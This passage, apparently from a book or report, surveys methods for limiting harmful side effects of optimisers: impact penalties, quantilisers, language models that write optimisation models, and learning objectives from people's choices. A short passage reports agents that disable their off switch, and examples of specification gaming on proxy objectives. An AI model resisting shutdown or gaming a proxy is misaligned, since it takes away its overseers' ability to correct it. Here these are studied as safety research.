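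### Harmless and harmful change

A poor measure of change can also make the penalty useless. One simple measure is whether the robot can get back to the baseline. After one irreversible change it can't, so breaking a hundred vases brings no larger penalty than breaking one. In one test, the robot had to push a box out of its way, and any push was irreversible. With this measure, the robot took the shortest route and jammed the box in a corner. It pushed the box to the side when the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility, so it could still move the box later.

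These measures count how much changes, regardless of how much anyone cares. If the vase in the six-square room were a paper cup, crushing it would still make five of 11 states unreachable and incur a penalty of 0.45. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from people's feedback.

Designers also face a difficult choice about whether to penalise gains in what a robot can achieve, as well as losses. If someone is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch increases what the robot can achieve later, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from doing so. Attainable utility preservation discourages this by penalising gains too, but it also penalises improvements that people would welcome.

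### Setting the weight

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight, λ, and lowering it until the robot does something useful. In the six-square room, a robot with the attainable-utility penalty stays put when λ is above about 31, goes around the vase when λ is between 31 and 4.2, and breaks it below that. Lowering λ gradually would work here because the robot would go around the vase before λ was low enough for it to break the vase. But if furniture blocked the bottom row, the robot would break the vase as soon as λ was low enough for it to do anything useful.

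Turner and colleagues tested their method, attainable utility preservation, in five grid worlds, each designed to expose a particular fault. The full version passed all five. An ordinary learning agent failed three, and relative reachability, with its original baseline, failed two. Attainable utility preservation also failed when its baseline was changed or gains were ignored, so Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass with the same design choices. A version of their method that learned without a model of the world still disabled its off switch.

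These results show that specific faults can be fixed with specific changes, but the way β was chosen makes the penalties look better than they should. For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues picked the β that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the robot couldn't see. A designer who could calculate that score for a real task wouldn't need the penalty.

### Leaving other agents able to act

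Both penalties measure what the robot itself can still do. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still use it, but shorter people can't. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for judging a plan by what other agents can do afterwards. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes considering the wellbeing and agency of others, and quotes the observation that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

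Klassen and colleagues work with symbolic planners, which describe the world as a list of facts and each action by the facts it requires, adds and removes. In their main example, a truck drives to a factory and leaks oil onto every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it drives straight to the factory, the oil blocks all three animal goals. Cleaning well-chosen squares can leave only one goal blocked.

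To find such a plan, the researchers add bookkeeping steps to the problem. After the truck reaches the factory, the planner must account for each animal's goal, either by showing that the animal can reach it, which adds no cost, or by accepting a fixed cost. An ordinary planner that minimises total cost then blocks as few goals as possible. The designer can assign higher costs to some goals.

The researchers also tried minimising the number of changed facts, a more literal way of changing as little as possible. This reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but left all three animal goals blocked. In another problem, it reduced the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The number of changes therefore seems to be a poor guide to harm, even in a world this small.

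In five of 12 test problems, three of them versions of the same problem, ordinary plans blocked at least one goal. The new method avoided this in all of them except the truck problem, but it took far longer. Tripling the number of objects in one storage problem by adding irrelevant ones raised the new method's total time from 17 seconds to 102, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the lists of possible goals by hand, so the designer still has to list something. Listing what people may want to do is probably easier than listing every way to stop them, and one goal can cover many harms. For example, the goal of a clear path to the fountain rules out leaving oil, a fallen tree or a parked truck in the way. But the method can sacrifice goals that aren't on the list, and it considers only what others can do after the plan is finished.

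The planner's vocabulary also needs a fact for each kind of damage. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out that people who build a model by hand usually develop its goal at the same time, so the two fit together. Someone using a model learned from data may not know what it contains and may leave more out of the goal. But a learned model may also include facts about vases that a handmade one would omit, which would allow a planner to protect them.

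### Choosing at random among good options

Another approach leaves the objective alone and limits how hard the solver optimises it. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which takes options from a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take, ranks them by the objective, and picks one at random from the top share q. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, explains in its summary *New paper* (2015) that picking from the top 10% can't cause more than 10 times the expected harm of picking from the base distribution.

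The bound holds because restricting the choice to a share q makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each option's probability times its harm, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

Recall the solver whose proxy is right except that one plan in 10,000 gets the top score and has a true value of −100. A quantiliser would do as follows:

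| Picks from | Chance of a flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.65 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 1.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | −6.9 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | −100 |

Picking from the top 10% of plans beats taking the best of 100 random plans, which scored 1.49 on average. But the designer must still choose q, the fraction of top plans to pick from, without knowing how common the flaws are. *Embedded Agency* warns that making q smaller seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

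The bound also depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a bad output is already easy to reach from the base. Even a method that could steer the outputs only a limited amount reduced the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, while the proxy reward was 0.87.

Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. If a robot takes ten steps and picks each from the top 10% of actions, a particular harmful sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Ranking whole sequences instead of single steps limits the increase to a factor of 10 again, but the quantiliser then needs a base distribution over complete plans.

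In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) argues that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the objective leaves out. Otherwise, people's usual actions might look safe on average only because a few very beneficial ones offset the harmful ones, and a quantiliser could drop those few and keep the harmful ones.

Carey compared quantilisers with optimisers and with programs that imitated people in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its proxy measured how far it leaned, so the optimiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers got better true scores than optimisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, by copying the top 1% of demonstrations, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The tests are good evidence against optimising a bad proxy, but much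 weaker evidence that quantilising improves on copying people.

### Tests with language models

Researchers have begun to study side effects in AI agents built on language models, though according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they have mostly tested agents for them. For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention.

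Some studies have also tried penalizing side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted one such penalty, attainable utility preservation, for a language model playing a text game. This reduced the model's rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% at a similar reward.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that do favours for one another, including favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less. The penalty applied to a harm the researchers had already identified, so it is a weaker test of protection against harms nobody listed.

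These tests went beyond grid worlds, but only to games and artificial tasks. The penalty Google tried on real roads applied only to congested segments its researchers had picked, so it wasn't a general penalty on side effects.

### What these methods would do for residents

Traffic on residential streets is a hard case for all of these methods. The noise stops when the cars leave, and everyone can still get everywhere afterwards, so the simplest version of relative reachability would give the traffic no penalty. An attainable-utility penalty could account for the noise if one of its auxiliary functions rewarded quiet, but a route planner's model usually contains only roads and travel times, not noise.

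The harm also comes from many cars together. One more car changes a street very little compared with that driver staying at home, so an app that assesses each trip separately could send a thousand cars there with almost no penalty. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, note that existing work has studied the side effects of a single agent's actions. Penalising the side effects of the whole traffic plan would help, but it requires a baseline. If the side streets are already full, using current traffic as the baseline would penalise clearing them. The alternative is to compare with traffic without the app, but the Los Angeles and Italian simulations made different assumptions about that traffic.

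Klassen and colleagues' approach fits better because a planner could check whether residents can still cross the road or get out of their driveways. Someone would have to list those goals and weigh each against drivers' time.

A quantiliser would need a record of drivers' habits. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 drivers in the earlier example used the side streets before they had an app. If the app picks at random from the fastest 10% of the recorded trips, half of its picks will be side-street trips, so it will send 500 cars there, ten times the old traffic and the most the bound allows. Picking from the fastest 25% would send 200, which is the best number if each car's harm to residents is equivalent to 6 minutes of driving. But a designer who knew to choose 25% would already have a figure for that harm and could add it to the objective.

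## Language models that write the optimisation model

Penalties on side effects limit the damage a solver can do with an incomplete formula. Another approach is to write a formula that captures the designer's intent more fully, and language models now do some of this work. A manager who would once have hired a specialist to turn a planning problem into equations can describe the problem to a chatbot and get back a plan, often without looking at the equations.

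### From a description to an answer

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into a plain-language description, a mathematical model and solver code. For the diet problem, a user would describe the price and contents of each food and ask for the cheapest adequate menu. The language model turns this description into decision variables, an objective and constraints. It then writes a program that passes them to a solver, which returns the $3.15 menu.

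Some of the language model's mistakes alert the user that something is wrong. If it misspells a variable's name, the program crashes. If it swaps the two calorie limits, so that a menu needs at least 2,250 calories and at most 2,000, the solver reports that no menu qualifies.

If the language model instead leaves out the limit of ten servings, the program returns ten servings of milk and about twelve of bread, for $2.91. This is a semantic error, meaning that the program runs but solves a different problem from the one intended. The user gets no warning, and the menu is cheaper than the correct one. Dropping a constraint can never raise the lowest possible cost, so a user may mistake the result for a better solution.

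### Why self-correction misses semantic errors

Zhou and colleagues had a language model write programs for IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial planning problems, and found more semantic errors than errors that stopped the program. When given three rounds to review and correct its work, the model fixed 66.7% of the errors that stopped the program but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. This is probably because a crash gives the model an error message to work from, whereas a program with a semantic error still runs and returns an ordinary-looking answer. The benchmark has only 42 problems, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large difference between them.

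The researchers' remedy, SemOPT, uses a second language model as a judge. They trained it on pairs of programs for the same problem, one that returned the known optimal value and one that ran but returned a different value. To get more incorrect programs, they deliberately introduced errors into correct ones, for example by reversing an inequality or deleting a constraint. The judge scores how well a program matches the problem description. If the first draft scores above 0.6, SemOPT accepts it. Otherwise, SemOPT searches through alternative approaches, equations and code, so it can abandon a bad approach instead of patching one equation.

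In one check, the judge gave 0.72 to a program that allowed only whole units of food, as its description required. When Zhou and colleagues changed the description to allow fractions but did not change the program, the score fell to 0.41. The judge had evidently learned to compare the program with the description, at least in this case.

SemOPT solved 97.6% of the problems in EasyLP, an easy benchmark, and 64.3% of those in IndustryOR when the judge chose the best of several attempts. The same language model solved 87.2% and 47.6% when prompted once. SemOPT's IndustryOR score is 27 of 42 problems, only two more than the best rival method.

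GPT-4.1 Nano, the model that wrote the code, was small, so these scores don't show what the best language models can do. But a larger model doesn't necessarily help. On a benchmark of complex linear problems, SemOPT scored 82.9% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 82.0% with the much larger Qwen3-Max.

Zhou and colleagues examined the 40 problems that SemOPT still got wrong on the three harder benchmarks. The mistake was in the mathematical model in 28 cases (15 of them involving constraints), in the general approach in nine and in the code in only three. Most of the mistakes were therefore made before the coding began, as also happened when people turned bankruptcy law into software.

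### The right value from the wrong model

In these accuracy scores, a program counts as correct if its optimal value matches the known one. Researchers use this match as a proxy for whether the program fits the description because they can check it automatically.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' problems, an investor has to invest a total of 200,000 yuan. SemOPT instead wrote a constraint that the total be at most 200,000 yuan. The best plan used the whole sum, so SemOPT's model gave the same optimal value as the correct one. If every available investment lost money, the best plan under the correct model would still invest all 200,000 yuan, while the best plan under SemOPT's would invest nothing.

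Zhou and colleagues estimated how often this happens by auditing SemOPT's models for 100 linear problems. The value matched in 49 cases, and the model was correct in 47 of them. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found higher error rates for some language models. They had experts label the errors in 6,292 optimisation models and programs that 13 language models had written for 484 problems. Depending on the language model, up to 31.1% of the programs with a matching value still contained an error.

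| Where the error was | Example | Number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Allowing fractions of things that come only in whole units | 1,126 |
| Solver code | Leaving out a constraint that the mathematical model includes | 675 |
| Constraints | Turning "exactly two" into "at most two" | 571 |
| Objective | Getting a sign wrong, so that the solver seeks the opposite | 92 |

Errors in variables were about twice as common as errors in constraints here, but half as common among SemOPT's remaining mistakes. The difference is probably because Zhou and colleagues traced only mistakes that changed the optimal value. If a delivery model wrongly allows half a truck but the best plan uses whole trucks anyway, the optimal value is still correct and the error isn't counted. The error will matter if the company runs the same model on next week's orders and gets a plan for 3.4 trucks.

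### Checking a program without knowing the answer

Someone with a real planning problem has no known value to compare the program's result with. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the solver to turn the program into small questions that a language model can answer from the problem description.

In one example, a timber company has storage for 200,000 units, but the faulty program divides this by 10,000 and so limits the stock to 20. The solver produces plans with stocks of 19, 20 and 21, and the language model judges from the description whether each is acceptable. It should accept all three, but the program forbids the third, and this disagreement exposes the error. Other questions test the objective by giving the language model the purchases, sales and stock levels and asking for the profit. In the example, its figure differs from the program's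 because the program charges for the same storage several times.

With GPT-4o, programs that passed every check were correct 91.5% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 65.5% for the system's answers overall. But only about a third as many programs passed as were correct, so most correct programs would still need a person to check them. With R1, a model trained for reasoning, programs that passed were correct only 78.5% of the time. Both models are old, and a model that reasons better might pass more correct programs and catch more faulty ones.

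A stronger model would not necessarily remove the method's two blind spots. If the language model misreads the description when it writes the program, it may misread it the same way when it answers the questions. Abdul Rahman and colleagues found this with the meaning of "start time" in a shift-scheduling problem. The questions also come from the program's constraints, so none targets a requirement that the program leaves out, such as the limit of ten servings.

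Li and colleagues instead use a team of language-model agents that separately review the objective, variables, constraints and code, and the system combines their findings. The team raised no false alarm for 85.3% of 484 correct models, compared with 48.3% for a single reviewer. When the researchers planted one error in a correct model, the team's first diagnosis gave the exact type of error 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the single reviewer. The diagnosis could help a specialist decide where to look, but a user who can't read the equations would often get the wrong explanation.

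### Numbers that need work

Many benchmarks also make the task easier than it is in practice by putting every number in the description, ready to use. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) moved the numbers into separate tables and added irrelevant ones. In some versions, the language model had to calculate a missing figure, such as profit from revenue and expenses. In others, it had to forecast a figure from at least seven past observations.

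A program that didn't run scored 0, and one that ran scored 1 minus the relative error in its optimal value. The best average score was 0.77, although the models tested included Claude Opus 4.6. This measure is generous, because a program whose optimal value is wrong by 5% still scores 0.95.

The score also combines misreadings, such as using the wrong column, with bad forecasts. A bad forecast is an error in the data, like the one for vinegar in Dantzig's diet, and a program that contains one may still have the right constraints.

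### Requests that leave out a rule

So far, the description has contained everything the language model needed. Real requests often don't. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, call a request complete when every plausible way of filling in the missing details leads to the same model structure, meaning the same kinds of variables, objective and constraints. In symbols, a request P is complete when

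|{φ(P, c) : c is a plausible completion of P}| = 1

where φ(P, c) is the structure that results from filling in P with the details c. The vertical bars count the different structures, and there must be only one.

One of their examples is a request for a courier's route that doesn't mention whether the courier has to return to the depot. Suppose there are three stops. The depot is 6 minutes from A, 8 from B and 13 from C. A and B are 5 minutes apart, B and C are also 5 apart, and A and C are 9 apart. The two best orders take this long:

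| Order of stops | Finishing at the last stop | Returning to the depot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 16 minutes | 29 minutes |
| A, C, B | 20 minutes | 28 minutes |

The best order depends on whether the courier must return after the last stop, which is missing from the request. A program that assumes a return will choose A, C, B, which wastes four minutes if the courier can go home instead. A language model should therefore ask about the return before it writes anything.

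Taken strictly, the definition would make almost every request incomplete. A courier might plausibly also need a lunch break or want to avoid a low bridge, and each would add a constraint. Someone still has to decide which completions are plausible enough to ask about.

Ge and colleagues' benchmark, OR-Clarify, avoids this difficulty by starting from complete problems. The researchers split each problem into separate facts, kept the numbers visible, and hid about half of the facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions that couldn't be inferred from the remaining text. This produced 100 cases with 178 hidden facts. The researchers rated 158 of these as important, because leaving one out could change the problem or make the model seriously wrong.

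The language model being tested questions a simulated user, another language model that knows the hidden facts but answers only what it is asked. Questioning ends when the tested model declares that it has enough information, or after 20 turns. A fact counts as recovered only if a question identifies it specifically, so "Is there anything else I should know?" does not count.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best off-the-shelf model, recovered all the important facts in 58.3% of runs, whether it asked open or multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 did so in 44.9% of runs with multiple-choice questions. In that format, the four models tested asked only two or three questions per run and made between 0.46 and 0.71 silent assumptions. A silent assumption is a hidden fact that the model treats as settled without checking it, such as whether the courier returns to the depot.

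Asking more questions helped, but it had a considerable drawback. The researchers' method, InterOPT, keeps a list of unresolved gaps and chooses its next question from them. They compared it with ordinary prompting and with the interview stage of an earlier system, ORPilot, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the language model for all three.

| Method and type of question | Runs that recovered all important facts | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
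|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting, multiple choice | 50.6% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| InterOPT, multiple choice | 67.5% | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary prompting, open | 47.2% | 3.2 | 0.68 |
| InterOPT, open | 53.8% | 4.8 | 0.56 |
| ORPilot interview, open | 58.3% | 4.9 | 0.27 |

The cases averaged fewer than two hidden facts each, so most of InterOPT's ten multiple-choice questions can't have uncovered a new one. A busy manager might give up before answering them all. With open questions, by contrast, InterOPT stopped too soon in 40.6% of runs.

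How much an interview recovers depends on more than the number of questions. ORPilot's interview recovered more than InterOPT did while asking about the same number of open questions. A version of InterOPT without its second stage, which chooses among candidate questions, asked 9.5 open questions and recovered all the important facts in only 50.6% of runs.

Real users would make the language model's task easier in some ways and harder in others than the simulated user does. They might volunteer a rule while answering another question, or give a useful reply to a catch-all question. But the simulated user has a ready answer for every hidden fact, whereas real people may notice a requirement only when they see a plan that breaks it, as Dantzig did with salt. Ge and colleagues measure how well a language model finds out what someone already knows, which is easier than helping a person discover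 what they want.

### Requests that leave out a number

A missing number is easier to notice than a missing rule. A program that calculates wages needs a figure for the wage. If the description doesn't give one, the language model has to guess, and other software can find the guess by comparing the numbers in the code with those in the description. A program can run without a rule that vehicles must return to the depot, so a language model that omits the rule doesn't have to put in a guess that other software could find.

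Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, built a system that works this way. It identifies the guessed numbers, asks the user about them, puts the answers into the code and solves the problem again. The researchers tested it on 1,723 cases from seven benchmarks, after replacing the numbers that most affected the answer with phrases such as "a certain wage". These are the shares of cases in which the optimal value matched the known one on four of the benchmarks:

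| Benchmark | Keeping the guesses | Asking the user | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP (moderately complex linear problems) | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| EasyLP (small linear problems) | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| IndustryOR (industrial problems) | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexLP (complex linear problems) | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

Asking questions greatly improved the results on all seven benchmarks, but the version that asked could also revise its remaining guesses after each answer, which may explain part of the gain. The 34.2% for guesses on EasyLP is surprisingly high. Some of these public problems may have been in the language model's training data. If so, the true benefit of asking would be larger than the table shows.

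The test conditions were very favourable to the system. The simulated user always gave the exact number, even when asked whether it was above or below some value. A real manager might say "about forty", give a monthly figure instead of a weekly one, or not know. The researchers also hid numbers according to how strongly they affected the answer, which is close to how the system decides what to ask about first. Even so, asking about the most influential numbers first made almost no difference to the average score, which was 66.4% with this ordering and 66.1% without it.

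The quality of the first translation mattered far more. When Sadeghi and colleagues replaced their usual program-writing model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 87.6% to 44.4% on NL4LP and from 64.3% to 9.5% on IndustryOR. Correct numbers don't fix a program with the wrong constraints. On ComplexLP, the system matched the known value in only 46.0% of cases even when the description included every number, so missing numbers explain only part of its poor score there.

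### One message or a conversation

Someone who can't answer a list of questions may still recognise a bad plan. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested whether a language model finds better solutions when people can react to its proposals. Their test problem, simplified from a real one in San Francisco, was to assign each of ten schools one of three start times, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, possible schedules.

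The researchers created 436 simulated stakeholders, such as parents, principals and transport coordinators. Each had a hidden formula that combined three goals:

- a convenient start time at one particular school
- a limit on how many students start at the same time, which affects the cost of buses
- a limit on the average change from current start times

The simulated stakeholders expressed these goals in ordinary language, half of them precisely and half through remarks such as "mornings are hard for families". The assistant, based on GPT-4.1, succeeded if it found a schedule with the highest possible score on the stakeholder's formula.

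| What the assistant had to work with | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One ordinary message | 16.7% |
| One message from a stakeholder told to share everything | 26.3% |
| A conversation | 65.1% |

Precise language alone wasn't enough. The assistant succeeded 33.5% of the time when precise stakeholders tried to share everything in one message, compared with 56.9% in conversations with vague stakeholders.

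Drossman and colleagues attribute the difference to stakeholders discovering their preferences as they see concrete schedules. The experiment can't establish this, because each simulated stakeholder's instructions contained its whole formula from the start. The stakeholders may have held back a goal until a schedule violated it, but they didn't form new goals, unlike Richardson's planners, who do so when they find out what is possible.

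The conversations also gave the assistant more chances. The stakeholder had a tool that showed when a schedule reached the highest possible score, and the researchers counted the best schedule from each conversation. The assistant ran the solver about six times per conversation. If each of six attempts had an independent 16.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time, even if the assistant learned nothing from the conversation. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but the comparison would still be fairer if the assistant could propose six schedules in reply to a single message.

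The more detailed feedback does seem to have helped, however. Among vague stakeholders, the success rate was 44.0% for those who learned only whether a schedule was the best possible and 69.7% for those who also learned which goals it met, even though the second group's conversations were shorter.

The most successful version of the assistant could only call four functions, which fixed or ruled out a school's start time, changed the weight on an objective, set a limit on an objective, or removed a constraint. With GPT-4.1, a general-purpose version that wrote code from scratch, with no background on the problem, succeeded 31.4% of the time. With GPT-5, the general-purpose version improved to 44.7%, while the four-function version stayed about the same, at 63.3%. Newer models may narrow the difference further.

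Another version of the assistant, which had background information but still wrote its own code, introduced a semantic error during a conversation. It offered to leave some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal, who had no way of knowing what this would do to the model, agreed. The assistant then rewrote the constraints so that a school called McCoppin no longer needed a start time, and the program still ran.

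The version with four functions couldn't make this mistake, because none of the functions can remove the rule that every school needs a start time. But this safety depends on specialists having written a correct model and foreseen what people will ask for. A parent with children at two schools might need the schools to start at different times, no matter which times. None of the four functions can express that, so the assistant would have to choose particular times for both schools and could miss a better schedule.

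## Learning the objective from people's choices

A driver may not be able to say how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a side street, but the roads they choose give evidence of it. Inverse optimisation reverses the solver's task by starting with the answers people chose and looking for a cost function under which those answers are best. When the choices form a sequence of steps, researchers usually call this inverse reinforcement learning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán in 1964.

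### One choice, many cost functions

Suppose that on each trip i a driver picks route xᵢ from the set Sᵢ of possible routes. The inverse problem is to find weights θ such that, for every trip,

cost(xᵢ; θ) ≤ cost(x; θ) for every route x in Sᵢ

Take the direct route, the mixed route and the main roads again, with 20, 25 and 28 total minutes and 8, 5 and 0 minutes on side streets. The cost is still total minutes plus w times side-street minutes, but now w is unknown. If the driver takes the main roads, then 28 ≤ 20 + 8w and 28 ≤ 25 + 5w. Every w of 1 or more satisfies both conditions, so they all explain the choice equally well. They stop agreeing when flooding slows the main roads to 60 minutes:

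| Value of w | Best route on a normal day | Best route during the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 5/3 | Main roads | Direct |
| Between 5/3 and 7 | Main roads | Mixed |
| Above 7 | Main roads | Main roads |

Watching the driver once during a flood would narrow the range. Watching a hundred more identical trips on dry days would not.

If the weight on travel time is also unknown, the problem gets worse, because setting both weights to zero makes every route equally good, which fits any choice. An inverse method therefore needs an extra rule for picking among the functions that fit.

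A driver who takes the mixed route causes the opposite problem, because no w makes that route best. Researchers then look for the weights that come closest. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, measure closeness by the suboptimality loss, which here is the weighted time of the chosen route minus that of the best route available. For the mixed route, the loss is smallest at w = 1, where it is 30 − 28 = 2 minutes. This result would imply that the driver counts a side-street minute double and wastes two minutes per trip. But if the driver can cope with only five minutes of side streets, the choice was not a mistake. The formula doesn't include that limit, and more trips of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more reliable.

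For large networks, the method in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) starts with a guess at the weights, solves for the best route, and compares it with the route the person took. It then raises the weight of each segment that only the solver used, lowers the weight of each segment that only the person used, and repeats. In a small example with two vans and five customers, two rounds reproduced the routes. To rule out setting all the weights to zero, the method also requires the person's route to beat the others by a margin. During learning, the solver uses weights that are one unit higher on every segment the person used and one unit lower on the rest.

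### Amazon's delivery drivers

Amazon computes a route for each delivery van, but drivers often change it because they know where to park, which roads are difficult and which stops go well together. In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran a contest to learn from these changes. Entrants received 6,112 past routes, with about 148 stops each, and had to predict the order in which drivers visited the stops on 3,072 others.

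*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2022) describes the winning entry. On 1,107 routes that Amazon rated highly, the drivers' tours took 12.9% longer than the quickest possible ones. Cook and colleagues looked for patterns in the drivers' tours and added them to their solver as constraints. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and visiting the stops in random order scores about 0.92.

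| What the solver took into account | Score |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 0.070 |
| Finishing each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Also keeping neighbouring zones together, in the order of their labels | 0.028 |
| Also following the order of zones on a similar past route | 0.020 |
| The driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

The zones are small planning areas that Amazon labels with codes such as A-2.1E. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues found that consecutive stops were in the same zone about 85% of the time. That is close to the maximum, because a typical route covers about 20 zones and so needs at least 19 moves between them. The last row of the table uses the driver's order, which a real planner wouldn't have in advance, but it shows that most of what remained to predict was the order of the zones.

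The winning entry scored 0.0248 on the contest's hidden routes, and the runner-up scored 0.0353. Cook and colleagues had found their patterns by studying the data, without using inverse optimisation. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues scored 0.0535 with a general inverse optimisation method that learned a weight for travelling between each pair of zones. They reached 0.0302, which would have come second, by using a better algorithm and adding penalties for breaking patterns that they and earlier entrants had noticed in the zone labels. Learning the weights helped, but people still made many of the decisions about what the formula should contain.

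Holani and colleagues, writing in August 2026, try to automate part of that work by learning rules and costs together. The analyst lists candidate rules, and the method learns a reward d for obeying each one. The person's choice should then minimise

ordinary cost − Σ dᵣzᵣ

where zᵣ is 1 if the choice obeys rule r and 0 otherwise. They tested this on a simulated production planner who maximised financial return but never made more than five products at one factory. Without a rule about the number of products, the method gave three possible aims exactly equal weight, which revealed nothing about what the planner wanted. With such rules on the list, it gave return by far the largest weight and detected the limit of five.

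On the Amazon data, a planner that used only the distances between zones scored 0.0633. Learning a separate cost for every pair of zones improved this to 0.0571, and two rules about grouping zones did almost as well alone, at 0.0573. Combining the rules with the learned costs gave 0.0533. Without the rules, the predicted routes moved between the larger groups of zones 24–32% more often than drivers did.

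A score of 0.0533 is well behind those of the best methods, so the study's main contribution is a model that people can read. A company can look at two rules and decide whether to keep them, which is much harder to do with a table of costs for every pair of zones. But the method can find only rules that someone put on the list, and a designer who would leave a requirement out of a handwritten objective may leave it out of the list too.

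It's also unclear whose preferences these methods learned. Cook and colleagues say they can't tell how far their method predicts drivers' decisions and how far it just reproduces Amazon's planning, because Amazon didn't release the tours it had proposed to the drivers. They also mention that sorting and loading can restrict a van's route. If warehouse staff pack the van zone by zone, a driver may finish one zone before starting the next because the next zone's parcels are at the back.

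Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, compare a computed route of 172 minutes with an actual one of 177. They attribute the longer route to a driver in the text but to Amazon's planning in the caption. They also find a compromise route of 174.5 minutes, and suggest giving companies several such options, since drivers may prefer familiar routes while the company wants cheap ones.

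The data included delivery windows for some parcels. Drivers missed 647 of these windows on the 1,107 routes, and Cook and colleagues' solver missed only slightly more, 667 to 695, when it ignored them. The researchers left the windows out because doing so had almost no effect on the score. That makes sense for predicting what drivers do, but customers who stayed home for a parcel might object to a planner that learned to ignore delivery windows.

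### Route preferences in Google Maps

Google's researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to a road network with about 200 million segments. The best route depends on arrival time, tolls, directness, road surface and preferences that vary from place to place, according to *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023). The researchers learned the weights for these factors from 110 million trips people made using Google Maps navigation, instead of setting them all by hand.

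One standard method they built on assumes that people usually, but not always, take the best route. The probability of a route is

P(route) = e^(−cost of the route) / Σ e^(−cost of each possible route)

and the method looks for costs that make the observed trips as likely as possible. With w = 1.5, for example, the main roads cost 28, the direct route 32 and the mixed route 32.5, so the driver should take the main roads about 97% of the time. A single trip along the direct route is then surprising but doesn't rule out the weight. Calculating this over a whole network is expensive. The researchers found that they could do it for only the next ten moves and assume the best route from there on, which gave slightly better routes and trained 70% faster.

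The study reports that route quality improved by 16–24%. It measures quality by how often the planner's top route exactly matches the one the person drove:

| Planner, tested on driving worldwide | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned costs | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The 16% is the relative increase from 42.8% to 49.6%, a rise of nearly seven percentage points. The 24% is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, for which the study has results only from its test cities. Exact matching counts a route as wrong if it differs from the driver's by even one segment, including when the driver would have liked it better. The result is strong evidence that the learned costs predict people's routes better than the hand-tuned penalties do, but weaker evidence that people were happier with the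 routes.

Much of the gain came from knowledge of particular streets. In the test cities, learning weights for general features such as distance and road type raised exact matches for driving from 42.7% to 45.5%. The largest model, which also had a separate adjustment for each road segment, reached 50.3%. One adjustment in Nottingham corrected an error in the map, which listed a road as private because it had a gate. The gate is never closed, and the model learned from drivers to send people through it. This improves directions, but the drivers took that road because the gate was open, not because they preferred private roads. The size of an adjustment doesn't show whether the model has learned a fact about the road or a preference of the drivers.

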